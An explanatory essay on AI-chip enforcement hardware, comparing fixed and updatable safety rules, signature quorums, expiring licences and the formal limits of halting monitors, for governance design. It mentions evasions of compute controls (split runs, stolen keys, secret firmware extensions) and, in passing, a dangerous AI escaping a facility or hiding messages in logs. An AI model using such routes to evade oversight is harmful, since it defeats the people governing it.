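# Fixed or Updatable Safety Rules in Enforcement Hardware

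## What an enforcement device contains and which parts can change

An enforcement device is hardware that checks a requested action against a rule and blocks the action if the check fails. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed such devices, called "provable contracts", for graphics processors, drones and DNA synthesis machines. Secure hardware would permit an action only after checking it against a formal specification. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) described a version for AI chips, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), in which a tamper-resistant processor attached to the chip verifies or enforces compliance with rules that can change later.

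The designer of an enforcement device must decide before it ships which parts can be changed later. A fixed rule prevents anyone from seizing control of it, but also prevents anyone from repairing it. If the rule can be changed, whoever can change it has power over every device sold for as long as the devices run.

For AI chips, the choice between fixed and updatable rules still mostly concerns planned devices. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed twenty proposed mechanisms and classed hardware off-switches and on-chip counting of computation as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Designers can therefore still choose either kind of rule, but this will be much harder once millions of chips are in data centres.

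### Five parts

Suppose an AI chip stops any training run that exceeds 10^26 operations unless a safety check has passed. Training is the computation that produces an AI model from data, and an operation is a single arithmetic step. An evaluator does the check elsewhere by testing the model, then issues a certificate that the developer loads onto the chip. Five parts of this device can each be either updatable or fixed, meaning that no one, including the maker, can change them after manufacture.

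| Part | In the example | What an error does |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking circuit | Circuitry that can stop data or instructions from reaching the processor | Forbidden runs continue, or permitted work halts |
| Checker | The program or circuit that counts operations and tests certificates | The count comes out too low or too high |
| Specification | "A training run above the threshold may continue only with a valid certificate from a listed evaluator" | A dangerous run falls outside the wording, or a harmless one inside it |
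| Parameters | The number 10^26 and the list of accepted evaluators | The threshold ages, or an evaluator closes |
| Update rule | Whose signatures a change needs, how many, and the public keys that test them | The wrong people can change the other parts, or nobody can |

The blocking circuit is the most physical of the five parts. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls it an interlock and places it on the only path by which data and instructions enter the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks through the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and able to halt essential operations when a valid licence is missing. A blocking circuit can also slow the chip instead of stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and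 Forzani, 2026) reports that, in a simulation of an Nvidia A100, cutting certain memory resources to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80 per cent. The paper treats detection and enforcement as separable problems, and that separation allows a designer to keep the blocking circuit fixed and the checker updatable.

The checker's task is harder because no single chip performs 10^26 operations. At 10^15 operations a second, one chip would need about 3,000 years, while ten thousand chips would need about four months. The count therefore has to pass between chips. In the scheme that Petrie and Aarne sketch, each interlock keeps a list of every chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds, with a separate count for each chip. The interlock sends this list with the data, and the receiving interlock keeps the higher count for each chip. Keeping separate counts prevents double counting.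 With a single running total, if one chip does 2,000 operations, sends the result to a second that does 1,000 more, and gets it back, the total can reach 5,000 when the true figure is 3,000. A list covering a million chips takes up roughly 30 megabytes.

The scheme's designers acknowledge that a developer could pass off results from an earlier run as ordinary outside data. They suggest that auditors vouch for such data or that the device hold it back for months. A checker without either safeguard would let a developer split one large run into several small ones, and this could be corrected after sale only if the checker can be updated.

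A bad parameter, such as a wrong threshold, can be corrected by changing one number, but a bad specification needs new wording and possibly new checker code. Ansari cites four known ways to evade a compute threshold: fine-tuning an existing model, transferring capabilities out of a larger one, enlarging a model after its initial training, and moving computation from training to use. A chip could count every operation correctly and still miss all four, because the fault would be in how the specification defines a single training run.

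### Signatures, firmware and the fixed base

A device uses digital signatures to accept changes from some people and refuse them from others. The signer holds a private key, which is a secret number, and uses it to compute a signature from a file. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the signature belongs to that exact file, but cannot produce a new one. The device can therefore recognise an authorised change using the public key, which need not be secret but must be protected from replacement.

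Firmware, which is software held in rewritable memory inside the device, controls most of what a chip does at a low level. But when the chip powers on, it first runs its boot ROM, code that the manufacturer set in the silicon and that normally nobody can rewrite. The boot ROM checks the signature on the next piece of code before starting it, and each piece then checks the one after it. *ASSURED* (2018) describes this arrangement, called secure boot, for small embedded devices. On the Sabre Lite, a circuit board that *HYDRA* (2017) uses, the fixed part also includes one-time memory that holds a short fingerprint of the public key. The boot ROM compares the key supplied with the software against that fingerprint, then uses the key to check the software. One-time memory often consists of fuses or antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage alters permanently.

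Signatures do not expire by themselves, so three-year-old firmware with a well-known flaw still carries a valid signature. With rollback protection, the device stores a version number that can only go up and refuses anything older. Once the number has gone up, reinstalling the previous version cannot undo a bad update, so somebody has to sign a newer version.

Even an updatable device therefore contains some code that cannot be changed. If an update could replace the code that checks signatures, some other code would have to check that update, and the chain has to end at code nobody can change. Ansari describes such a base in the H100, an Nvidia AI chip, with keys fused in at manufacture and secure boot that verifies signed firmware. A signed update cannot fix a flaw in that base. If a cryptographic method built into the hardware is later abandoned as unsafe, the hardware has to be replaced.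 Petrie and Aarne therefore want update signatures that would withstand a quantum computer.

The base also determines who controls the device. Suppose the firmware requires approval from five governments before it accepts a new threshold, but the boot ROM requires only the manufacturer's signature before it runs new firmware. The manufacturer can then sign firmware that omits the five-government rule. Anyone who can replace the code that applies an update rule can avoid the rule, so shared control has to be built into the part of the device that nobody can alter.

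### The choice

An update authority is a person or group able to satisfy a part's update rule. Capturing it means gaining use of it for a purpose it was not set up to serve. A fixed part has no update authority to capture, but it can be repaired only by replacing the device. An updatable part can be repaired remotely, but its update authority can weaken the safety rule for itself or its friends, or forbid legitimate use to everyone else.

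Replacing hardware is slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 1 to 4 years to put a hardware change into all leading AI chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older chips stop being useful for frontier work. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years. They call the first figure rough, and their estimate is for adding flexHEG hardware to chips that lack it, but the same delays would apply to replacing a design whose burned-in checker turned out to be wrong. A forced recall might be faster, but it would require finding the chips, and their owners may prefer the faulty ones.

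Updatable safety rules carry a risk even when the update authority is well-intentioned, because its signing keys can be compromised. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) describes how carmakers use a root key to authorise intermediate keys, which sign the vehicle firmware. An attacker who compromises this process can put malicious firmware into vehicles on a large scale, because a signature made with a stolen key is still valid. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents partly through signed hardware licences, states that whoever holds the trusted licence-signing key is the governance authority.

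Even a completely fixed specification can leave someone with authority over the chip. In the example, the chip accepts certificates from listed evaluators. If their public keys are burned in, those evaluators can approve any run or refuse every large one for the life of the chip. Petrie's security blocks, as Ansari describes them, keep the public keys in unchangeable memory, and each block needs periodic authorisation to keep working. Nobody can update the rule, but the issuer of licences can still turn the chip off. A fixed specification removes all outside authority only if the device can check it without outside help.

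### The same chip under four designs

If every part is fixed, nobody can change the device after sale. The owner can always do whatever the specification permits, and no government or thief can take that away through an update. Any mistakes made at the factory are permanent too. The threshold is the part most certain to become outdated. By the figure Ansari cites, the computation used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by roughly a thousand, so a limit that once caught only the world's largest training run would catch runs a thousandth the size of the largest. Better algorithms could also make the threshold too high, since a dangerous model may come to need far fewer than 10^26 operations. The set of trusted evaluators is fixed as well, so if one loses control of its private key, the chip will accept forged certificates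 until somebody scraps it.

**One signer** is the usual arrangement for connected devices. *RTFM* (2024), a paper on the guidance that device platforms give their developers, describes manufacturers keeping the private key so that only they can update the firmware. If the AI chip works this way, one company or regulator can correct the count, raise the threshold or drop a compromised evaluator within days. It can also delete the rule, set the threshold to zero or exempt its own data centres, and a court or government can compel it to do any of these things. The owner can do little except decline to install updates, and a designer can limit this by making the chip stop unless it regularly receives a new licence that specifies a minimum firmware version. Petrie and Aarne observe that with three-month licences an owner could still delay an update for three months. If the signer goes bankrupt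 and the key is lost, the chip becomes an all-fixed device even though nobody chose that.

A device can require **several signers and a waiting period** for each change. For example, a change might need valid signatures from five of seven named parties (k-of-n approval, with k = 5 and n = 7) and take effect ninety days after publication. One stolen key is then not enough to authorize a change. Any five parties acting together can still do everything the single signer could, and any three can stop a change by withholding their signatures. In general, k parties can act and n − k + 1 can block, so raising k makes capture harder but deadlock more likely. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that deadlock can be harmful, because if each update has a limited life and negotiators fail to agree on the next one, every device could lock down.

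The ninety days give owners and outsiders time to read the change and object. That helps only if some of them can act, such as by vetoing the change or moving their work to other hardware. The delay also applies to repairs, so a known hole stays open for three months, and publishing the fix may show attackers where to look. The chip also needs a clock that its owner cannot tamper with and proof of when the change was published.

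In a **tightening-only** design, updates can remove uses that the device permits but cannot add any. The update authority, whether one signer or several, can lower the threshold to 10^25 or remove an evaluator from the list. It cannot raise the threshold or add an evaluator, because either change would permit runs that the chip now refuses. A captured authority therefore cannot weaken the rule, but it can still forbid legitimate use, even by lowering the threshold to zero, unless the designer has also fixed a baseline of uses that no later update can forbid.

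If the device accepts only updates that tighten its rules, an update can stop the checker from allowing oversized runs but cannot stop it from refusing harmless ones. Evaluators can be removed from the list but not added, so once the last one is removed, the chip will never again permit a run above the threshold. The device must also verify that a proposed change tightens the rules, which is easy when the change lowers a number but hard when it replaces the checker's whole program.

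### What could settle it

The evidence on these designs comes from several sources, none of which covers the whole question. Published designs for AI hardware show what their proposers chose and which problems they left open, but not how the finished device fails, because nobody has run one. Proofs can establish exactly what a tightening-only rule guarantees, but only under definitions that a real chip may not satisfy. Models of error, capture and delay show how the best choice changes as those rates change. Researchers have measured some of these rates by counting mistakes in specifications, checkers and chips, though usually in systems much simpler than this one.

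Some devices already in use had fixed parts that failed, and others had changeable rules that somebody changed. These cases show what can happen but give little evidence of how often, because failures attract more attention than years of normal service. Smart contracts, which are programs that control money on a public blockchain, are better for estimating frequencies because there are many of them, some fixed and some changeable, and their histories are public. Those frequencies may not apply to enforcement hardware, because smart contracts are software and their losses are financial. Some smart contract systems also have waiting periods and approval councils with years of past decisions, so researchers can check whether anyone used the delay to stop a bad change.

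## What published designs for AI hardware say about updates

None of the main published designs makes every rule permanent. In the strictest design, two parties fix a rule when they sign it, but the rule lapses after a few weeks. In the loosest, a group of governments could replace the rules on every chip within minutes. The designs also differ on who must agree to a change and what happens to the chips if they cannot agree.

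### Amending a provable contract

Tegmark and Omohundro compare the guarantees of their hardware to immutable laws of physics, since the chip could no more run a forbidden program than a machine could run forever without energy. But they also allow for changes through provable meta-contracts, which are secure hardware that controls how people create and update other provable contracts. A meta-contract might define a voting procedure for changing a contract, or require every contract to obey local laws. They suggest that at the highest level, a meta-contract could encode basic human values that all contracts must satisfy.

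For the AI chip with the 10^26 limit, a contract would contain the limit and a meta-contract would set the condition for changing it. The definition does not specify who votes, how many votes a change needs, how chips already in use would receive the result, or whether anyone can amend the meta-contract. A second meta-contract could govern the first, but the series must end with either a rule that nobody can change or one that the authority it establishes can rewrite.

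Mathematical proof does not help decide who should hold that authority. Tegmark and Omohundro cite the code that guarded US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch, which was eight zeros for 15 years, as an example of poor security. A lock that provably opens only for the correct code would still have met its specification. Similarly, a device can provably follow its voting rule while a thief holds most of the votes.

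### A contract that ends

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a similar idea in software for AI agents, which are programs that make bookings and payments and send documents on someone's behalf. Two parties sign a formal contract. The agent then works inside a program called the Airlock, which controls everything the agent can do in the outside world. The Airlock carries out an action only if the agent supplies a correct proof that the action keeps to the contract.

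Let C(s) mean that situation s complies with the contract, and let D(i, s, s′) mean that action i, begun in s, could lead to s′. The agent must prove that C(s′) holds for every s′ that D allows, and that D allows at least one. Without the second condition, an action that the model did not cover at all would pass, because it would have no outcomes that could break the contract. The agent cannot see everything, so its proof must hold for every compliant situation that matches what it can see.

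In the main example, a travel agency's AI agent arranges a three-night trip for a family. It may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The parties settle these terms when they sign, including which AI model and prompt produce the ratings. A contract is formally defined by six components: the possible situations, the constraint, the agent's view, its tools, a control routine, and a test of whether the contract is active. None is a procedure for amending the constraint. Two parties could probably add one by treating the budget as part of the situation and including a tool that changes it when given proof that both have signed the change.

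Even without amendments, a bad clause can do only limited harm, because the contract expires. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so an agent could obey every clause and still arrange a useless trip. Under the thirty-day limit in their main example, the faulty contract would last a month at most.

An AI chip runs for years, so a designer who wants the same protection has to make something on the chip expire within the chip's working life. In Petrie's embedded off-switches, the licence expires, but its issuer cannot correct a fault in the security blocks themselves.

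### Changes every ten minutes

The flexHEG designs go further by letting people change the rules on the chip. Petrie and colleagues leave open who sets the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the concept he originated, Dalrymple (2025) asked for policies that the authorities can replace about every ten minutes to respond to an AI emergency.

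Dalrymple's specification gives the update authority power over availability (nobody can stop you from running a computation) only, and not over confidentiality (nobody else can read your data) or integrity (nobody else can alter it). The owner must be able to trust that the chip will never help anyone covertly spy on or tamper with the owner's work, whatever firmware it receives later. That guarantee has to be implemented in a part of the device that updates cannot change.

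Two further requirements limit how the authority can use its power. It may block computations only under policies it has disclosed, so it cannot use a secret policy to shut down a data centre. The chip must also work behind a data diode, a link through which data can physically flow in but not out. An isolated facility could then receive policies by broadcast without opening a channel through which secrets or a dangerous AI system could leave.

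Dalrymple wants the update rule to be updatable too, with "a quorum to change the quorum". One government or a small group could start the scheme and admit others later without manufacturing new chips. But if five of seven signers can approve a new list of signers, they can also remove the other two. A thief who holds five keys for a single day can replace all seven and keep control permanently.

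He also asks for updates that irreversibly rule out some future policies. For instance, the signers could promise that no later policy will restrict runs below 10^23 operations, and the chip would then reject any update that broke the promise. A device could start out almost fully updatable and become more fixed as its authorities learn which powers they can do without. A captured quorum is a problem here too, since it could irreversibly promise never to restrict its own kind of training run.

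The ten-minute cycle is hard to combine with a waiting period for public review. A designer who wants both would have to handle emergency changes separately, perhaps by letting the authority quickly impose a restriction that expires unless the signers confirm it through the slower process.

### Checking the signatures

The flexHEG proposal was published in three parts in April 2025. The second (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) and third (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discuss updates in detail. *Part II* presents k-of-n approval as a short program with four inputs: the new firmware, the signatures supplied with it, a list of authorised signers with their public keys, and the number of signatures required (k).

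1. The chip computes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters any part of the file.
2. It takes the first signature and looks up the signer's name. If the name is not on its list, it skips that signature.
3. If it has already counted a valid signature from that signer, it skips this one too. Otherwise one signer could send the same signature five times and pass for five people.
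4. It tests the signature against the fingerprint, using the public key in its own list. If the signature is valid, it adds the signer to the set of approvers.
5. It accepts the firmware as soon as the set contains k signers. If it runs out of signatures first, it refuses.

Suppose k is 5 and an update arrives with six valid signatures: two from signer A, one each from B, C and D, and one from a company that is not on the list. The chip counts four approvers and refuses the update.

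This program checks only who approved a file, not its version number, its date or what the firmware does. Other parts of the chip would have to stop an owner from reinstalling an old version, and any waiting period would need its own mechanism. An approved update can also change the list of signers and the approval logic, as Petrie and Aarne intend. Unless the designer prevents it, five signatures are therefore enough to approve firmware that requires only one signature for the next update.

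They suggest different approval thresholds for different kinds of change. A new version of the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a parameter within a set range. On the example chip, six of seven signers might have to approve new firmware, and four of seven could move the limit anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27. Four captured signers could then do some damage by changing the limit within that range, but they could not remove it.

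But the higher threshold makes repairs harder. Fixing a bug in the code that counts operations means changing code rather than a parameter, so it takes six signatures, and any two signers can block it. The chip cannot apply a lower threshold to repairs, because it cannot distinguish them from sabotage when both arrive as signed new code.

### Making owners install the update

An approved update still has to be installed on the chips. Petrie and Aarne think voluntary updates are enough for chips that only report how their owners use them, because each report identifies the rules it was made under. For devices that enforce rules, they propose expiring licences that require a minimum firmware version.

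If version 7 of the firmware undercounts operations and the signers approve version 8, the next licence requires version 8 or later. A chip on version 7 stops when its owner loads that licence, or when the old licence runs out if the owner never loads the new one. The owner can load both the licence and the firmware without an internet connection, so the scheme can work in an isolated facility.

The chip needs to know how long it has been running. Petrie and Aarne suggest either a secure clock or a counter of processor cycles. With a counter, an owner could leave chips idle to save up running time and use it after the rules have changed. Usage reports might reveal this.

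Short licences bring repairs quickly, but they give operators more work and more chances of an accidental stoppage. They also give the issuer more power, because the chips halt sooner if the issuer stops sending licences. It therefore matters whether the same signers control licences and updates. If one company issues the licences, it can switch off the chips by itself, even if seven governments share control over the rules.

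Updates can help detect past violations. Petrie and Aarne suggest running each improved checker over old usage logs as well as new ones. A developer who had disguised a forbidden run well enough to fool the first version would still risk discovery by a later one. With a fixed checker, the developer could keep using the same disguise for the life of the chip.

### Unanimous approval and its problems

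In *Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) apply these mechanisms to an agreement between states. In their basic configuration, every member of a small set of approvers, most likely major states or blocs, must sign each change. Each update expires after a set period, for example three months, and the chip then locks until its owner installs a newer version. If the approvers cannot agree on a new version, a fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

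The first firmware versions might expire after only a month so that bugs get patched quickly, and later ones could last longer. Aarne and Petrie prefer expiry to a system in which owners merely report their firmware version. With reporting alone, a state could wait until its rivals had installed a stricter version before installing its own. If the chips cannot be rolled back to old versions, only the state that waited could still break the new rule.

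The design requires unanimous approval for rule changes, on the expectation that major states will insist on it. Under majority voting, a coalition could write a rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly by one country, perhaps to force that country to share its technology. A powerful state would therefore bargain for enough votes to veto changes alone. Smaller states could share one approver's seat. Some states might still accept majority voting if they were unsure whether they would be in the coalition, because the power to overrule a single state also helps keep that state from becoming too strong.

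Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that when approval must be unanimous, the approver most tolerant of risk decides how strict the rules are. If six governments want to lower the limit to 10^25 and a seventh does not, the limit stays where it is. Adding approvers protects better against abusive rules, but it also makes it more likely that one of them will tolerate a great deal of risk, and it slows negotiations about a technology that changes quickly.

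Expiry creates a second problem, because any approver can threaten to lock all the chips by refusing to sign. The extension rule is meant to prevent this, but it creates a third problem. After all the approvers sign a stricter version, a few of them could secretly sign an extension of the old one for use in their own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a stricter version exists.

These two abuses pull in opposite directions. The arithmetic is that of any k-of-n rule, and with five approvers the choices include these:

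| Signatures needed to extend | Approvers needed to block an extension | Approvers needed to extend in secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

Requiring a majority is the balanced choice, but it gives little protection when there are few approvers. If there are three, any two can refuse to extend and make demands of the third.

Aarne and Petrie offer two other remedies for secret extensions. First, chips could prove remotely which version they are running, although a state could falsely claim that chips it had moved to a hidden data centre were lost in transit. Second, each approver's signing key could be kept inside a guarantee processor, the same kind of tamper-resistant processor that enforces the rules on the chips. This processor would number every signature and refuse to sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of such a system to further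 research.

### A veto in the hands of a cheat

The most troubling case that Aarne and Petrie describe is an approver that has found a way to bypass the rules on its own chips. It could refuse to sign any new version and wait for everyone else's chips to lock while its own kept running. It would benefit from both the bypass and the shutdown of its rivals' chips.

Letting a majority extend the current version prevents the shutdown but leaves the flaw in place, and the state exploiting it can still veto the fix. The other approvers can either extend the version and tolerate the bypass, or let it expire and lock only the chips where the bypass isn't in use. Replacing unanimity with k-of-n approval removes the single veto but brings back the risk of hostile coalitions that made unanimity attractive, so no signature threshold avoids both dangers.

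A simple model from the same report helps to show how much this matters. Aarne and Petrie set the value of staying in the agreement at 1, and the value of either losing an AI race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. Let W be the value of winning, d the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and p the chance that the first state to cheat wins the race. Cheating is not worthwhile as long as

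W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

With their example values of W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, cheating is worthwhile only if p is above 0.74. If W, the value of winning, is 2 instead, the threshold falls to about 0.56. They expect p to be higher under enforced rules than under an agreement that relies on monitoring alone, because a state with a bypass races against rivals whose chips still enforce the rules. A veto over the repair would make this worse, since p could stay high even after the rivals discovered the cheating. They acknowledge that the model is crude. It treats defeat by a rival as no better than a global catastrophe, which probably understates the temptation to cheat.

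They also consider keeping the veto on purpose. If advanced AI could endanger everyone, there is a case for letting any major state halt its development. The veto would be easier to accept if it covered only chips for research and development, while chips that run hospitals or power grids kept working under a permanent minimum set of permissions.

### Permissions nobody can withdraw

Such a minimum is a baseline that the chip would fall back on when its current rules expire, instead of locking completely. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights. The chip would permit any computation at a small enough scale, so no later authority could use it to suppress small AI models everywhere.

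A generous baseline would ease several of the problems above. An approver would have less leverage from refusing to sign, and the extension rule might become unnecessary. States might also accept being outvoted if they could fall back on the baseline. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that this would satisfy a major state, because the baseline would still exclude it from frontier research indefinitely.

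In Petrie and Aarne's version, the baseline partly slows the chip down and nobody can revoke it. They find the right level hard to choose, because a baseline that permits too much leaves little to govern, while one that permits too little is hardly better than none.

A flaw in the baseline would be very hard to fix. Suppose the baseline allows any run below 10^23 operations, but a bug in its counting code lets a much larger run through. The signers can publish a correction, but they cannot force an owner to install it, because a baseline they could replace by force would not protect against them. An owner could then exploit the bug by letting the current rules expire. Petrie and Aarne call this a major downside, and it applies to any other permanent restriction on future rules.

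The baseline is therefore the part of an updatable chip that most needs to be correct when the chip leaves the factory, which is a reason to keep it simple. Petrie and colleagues discuss a maximum cluster size as a minimal rule for small-scale use. Counting connected chips is much simpler than tracking operations across all of them.

Other limits on future rules are harder to specify. States would like a guarantee that no later rule will single them out, but Aarne and Petrie see no technically precise way to express that. They think it is more feasible to build a ratchet, which lets the rules become only more permissive. A designer can create one by leaving out forced updates, because owners will then install only the updates that give them more options. Owners then don't have to worry that a later rule will make their chips report to somebody, but nobody can add a restriction when a new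 danger is discovered or force owners to patch the original firmware.

A ratchet of this kind would suit a world that had just had a serious AI accident. The first rules could forbid every workload above a moderate limit, and later updates could add exceptions for types of work experts had come to consider safe. But better algorithms might eventually make runs below the limit dangerous, and no update could lower the limit.

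This ratchet turns in the opposite direction from a tightening-only rule, and neither is the same as the irreversible promises that Dalrymple wants.

| One-way rule | What can change | What nobody can do later |
|---|---|---|
| Tightening-only | The device permits fewer uses over time | Permit a use that the device now refuses |
| Ratchet of Aarne and Petrie | The device permits more uses over time | Forbid a use that the device now permits |
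| Irreversible promise of Dalrymple | The authority has fewer policies to choose from over time | Adopt a policy that the authority has given up |

A tightening-only rule protects the public from an authority that wants to weaken safety, while the ratchet protects owners from an authority that wants to take away what they have. Dalrymple's version can protect either group, depending on the promise. Only the ratchet works without the chip comparing old and new rules, because owners compare them themselves when they decide whether to install an update. The other two need a chip that can verify the comparison.

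### The update mechanism as a target

A mechanism that can change every chip is valuable to an attacker as well as to a regulator. Aarne and Petrie expect physical tampering to be slow, because somebody has to work on the chips themselves, but a firmware flaw might let one state free large numbers of chips from the rules very quickly. They think this possibility could make states reluctant to join an agreement with enforced rules. Petrie and Aarne also note that an attacker with physical access to a device that lacks the right protection can run unsigned firmware on it. Requiring more signatures for each update would not prevent this.

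States may also suspect that a chip's designer left a backdoor in it. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. One of their answers is to give each chip two guarantee processors, made by rival blocs to the same specification, and to lock the device whenever the outputs differ. An update that changed the outputs would have to be installed on both processors, so the hardware would in effect give each bloc a veto. They reject a cheaper plan in which each bloc builds the processors for the other's chips, because hidden flaws in the licence mechanism could let the builder restrict the other bloc.

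In Petrie and colleagues' design, a circuit separate from the guarantee processor wipes the chip's secrets when the enclosure detects tampering, and can also destroy the chip. They keep this circuit separate so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Someone who captured the update authority could then lock every chip but could not use this circuit to destroy them, and a legitimate authority that regained control could unlock them.

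### What exists so far

Most of the basic components, such as signed firmware, secure boot and rollback protection, are already in common use. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra provide security components that Aarne and Petrie think a flexHEG could use. But these components have not yet been combined, and off-switches and on-chip counters lack working prototypes, so an update process has little to update.

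Of the designs described here, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* has the most finished work. Ciliberto and colleagues have published their definitions and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. Their software governs an agent's actions but does not control what an AI chip computes. They have not yet evaluated whether people can write contracts that capture what they want, or whether agents can find the proofs in time.

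Software may also be easier to secure than hardware. Dalrymple points to HACMS, a US defence research project that ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that engineers can produce software with no exploitable bugs. He considers protection against physical and electromagnetic attacks less certain. His own design divides the task into six smaller problems, and not all of them have been completely solved.

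Petrie and Aarne set out a development plan with four projects, costing between $10 million and $100 million: a tamper-evident enclosure, a trustworthy guarantee processor, a reliable record of what the AI chips compute, and automatic checks on that record. They estimate that the projects would take roughly 50 to 90 person-years in total, not counting the work of combining the parts. They think deployment could follow within two to four years if the result fits easily into existing hardware. Otherwise, it would have to wait for chip designers to build the result into new models.

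None of the four projects is devoted to the update process. The feature list for the guarantee processor includes rollback protection and hardware for checking signatures. It doesn't include the secure clock that expiring licences would need, although accurate timekeeping is among the overall design goals. Limits on the update authority are even further off. Aarne and Petrie consider a baseline very challenging for early versions, though they think designers might add it later, and they see similar technical difficulties with rules about future rules. If development goes in that order, the first chips with updatable rules will have the fewest protections against the people who update those rules.

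## What can be proved about rules that may only be tightened

The restriction that a device's rules may only be tightened is simple enough to prove mathematically, and the proof holds no matter who has the signing keys. But the restriction protects against very little besides loosening.

### The permitted set

Whether an AI chip may perform its next operation depends on what it has already done, because the count may be about to pass 10^26. The rule therefore applies to histories, which are sequences of everything the device does, and not to single actions. Let A(t) be the set of histories that the device permits after its t-th update, and let A(0) be the set it permits when it leaves the factory. An update is a tightening if

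A(t+1) ⊆ A(t).

After a tightening, the device permits only histories that it already permitted. If it accepts only tightenings, then A(t) ⊆ A(t−1) ⊆ … ⊆ A(0), so no series of updates can make it permit something that the factory rule forbade. This holds no matter who signs the updates, even a thief with all seven keys. The proof depends on the device rejecting every other kind of update, and the guarantee is only as useful as the factory rule is good.

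### What a device can enforce by halting

*Defining Liveness*, by Alpern and Schneider (1985), separates two kinds of requirement on a program. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, such as a run passing 10^26 operations without a certificate. A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens, for example that every run with a valid certificate eventually finishes.

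The formal definitions depend on whether later events can remedy a violation. Alpern and Schneider treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of executions.

- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite opening part that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite opening part has at least one continuation that brings it into P.

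A chip that passes the limit without a certificate violates a safety property, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. The rule that every certified run must eventually finish is a liveness property. Nobody can identify a moment when the chip broke this rule, because an unfinished run could still finish later. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

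Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied what a monitor can enforce if it checks a program step by step and halts it when the next step would break the rule. This class includes firewalls, most hardware enforcement mechanisms, and a checker with a blocking circuit. Such a monitor has access to only one execution, so it has to evaluate each execution by itself. It has no access to future steps, so it has to treat a violation as final even if the program might make up for it later. It also has to reject a bad execution after a finite number of steps. Schneider showed that any rule meeting these three conditions is a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties.

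Halting cannot enforce every safety property. "No user waits more than an hour" is a safety property because any violation occurs at a definite point, the end of the hour. But stopping the chip will not serve the user. Ciliberto and colleagues can enforce a deadline in their travel contract only because ending the contract also satisfies the deadline. An enforcement device can therefore prevent certain runs but cannot guarantee that the permitted ones happen.

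Secrecy rules are harder still, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the chip would have produced if the secret had been different. A monitor that observes only one execution cannot determine this. Schneider points out that removing executions can even break a secrecy rule. For example, x reveals nothing about y when every combination of their values is possible, but it reveals y completely if only the combinations in which they match remain.

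Allowing only updates that tighten the rules does not by itself meet Dalrymple's requirement that the update authority have power over availability but none over confidentiality. Suppose an update halts any run whose training data contain a certain passage. The chip now permits fewer histories, so the update is a tightening, but anyone who sees the halt learns something about the owner's data. To meet the requirement, a designer would also have to limit what information a refusal may depend on, or who can see the refusal.

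### Adding a checker instead of replacing one

If two monitors run in series and either can halt the program, the program continues only when both allow it. The device then permits A₁ ∩ A₂, a subset of each, so even a badly written second monitor cannot permit anything the first forbids. The intersection of two safety properties is also a safety property, so the combination stays within what a halting monitor might enforce.

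A device can therefore guarantee that updates only tighten its rules, without comparing any rules, by keeping the old checker and adding the new one behind it. A malicious new checker could refuse harmless runs, but it could not release a run that the factory checker blocks.

This works only if the new checker can do nothing except halt the device. If it can also write to the memory where the factory checker counts operations, it can reset the count to zero. Some part of the device must therefore keep the checkers separate, and updates must not be able to change that part.

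The checkers also accumulate. After five years of monthly updates, a chip would run the factory checker and sixty others, and it could never drop one, even if a later checker made it redundant. Each would keep making the same false refusals as when it was installed.

### Rules that together forbid everything

Two rules can each be sensible but unworkable together. Suppose one update requires the chip to log every output before release, so that auditors can inspect it. Another forbids the chip from writing a log while the model is loaded, so that the model cannot hide messages there. Together they prevent the chip from releasing any output while the model is loaded. The chip could still unload the model, log and release the output, and then reload the model, but this would be far too slow for most uses.

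To protect confidential data, a third update requires the chip to erase all unreleased outputs whenever it unloads the model. Now the chip can never release an output again. Any two of these rules would still allow releases, so a reviewer who compared the new rule with each old one separately would find no conflict.

A check for logical contradictions would not find it either, because an idle chip satisfies all three rules. Schneider observes that enforcing a stricter policy always enforces a looser one too, and that the strictest policy permits no executions. A test for tightening would also accept that policy. The signers could guard against such accidents by testing each update on a set of ordinary jobs before approving it.

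Rules that require service can conflict even more directly. Alpern and Schneider's proofs use a machine with two states, a and b. One rule requires the machine to end up permanently in state a, and another requires it to end up permanently in state b. At any moment the machine could still satisfy either rule, but it can never satisfy both.

### Mistakes and end dates

Suppose the signers mean to lower the limit to 10^25 but publish 10^15 by mistake. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second would reach the new limit in one second. Even if everyone quickly agreed that this was a typing error, every device that had installed the update would reject the correction, because it would permit histories that the mistaken limit forbids.

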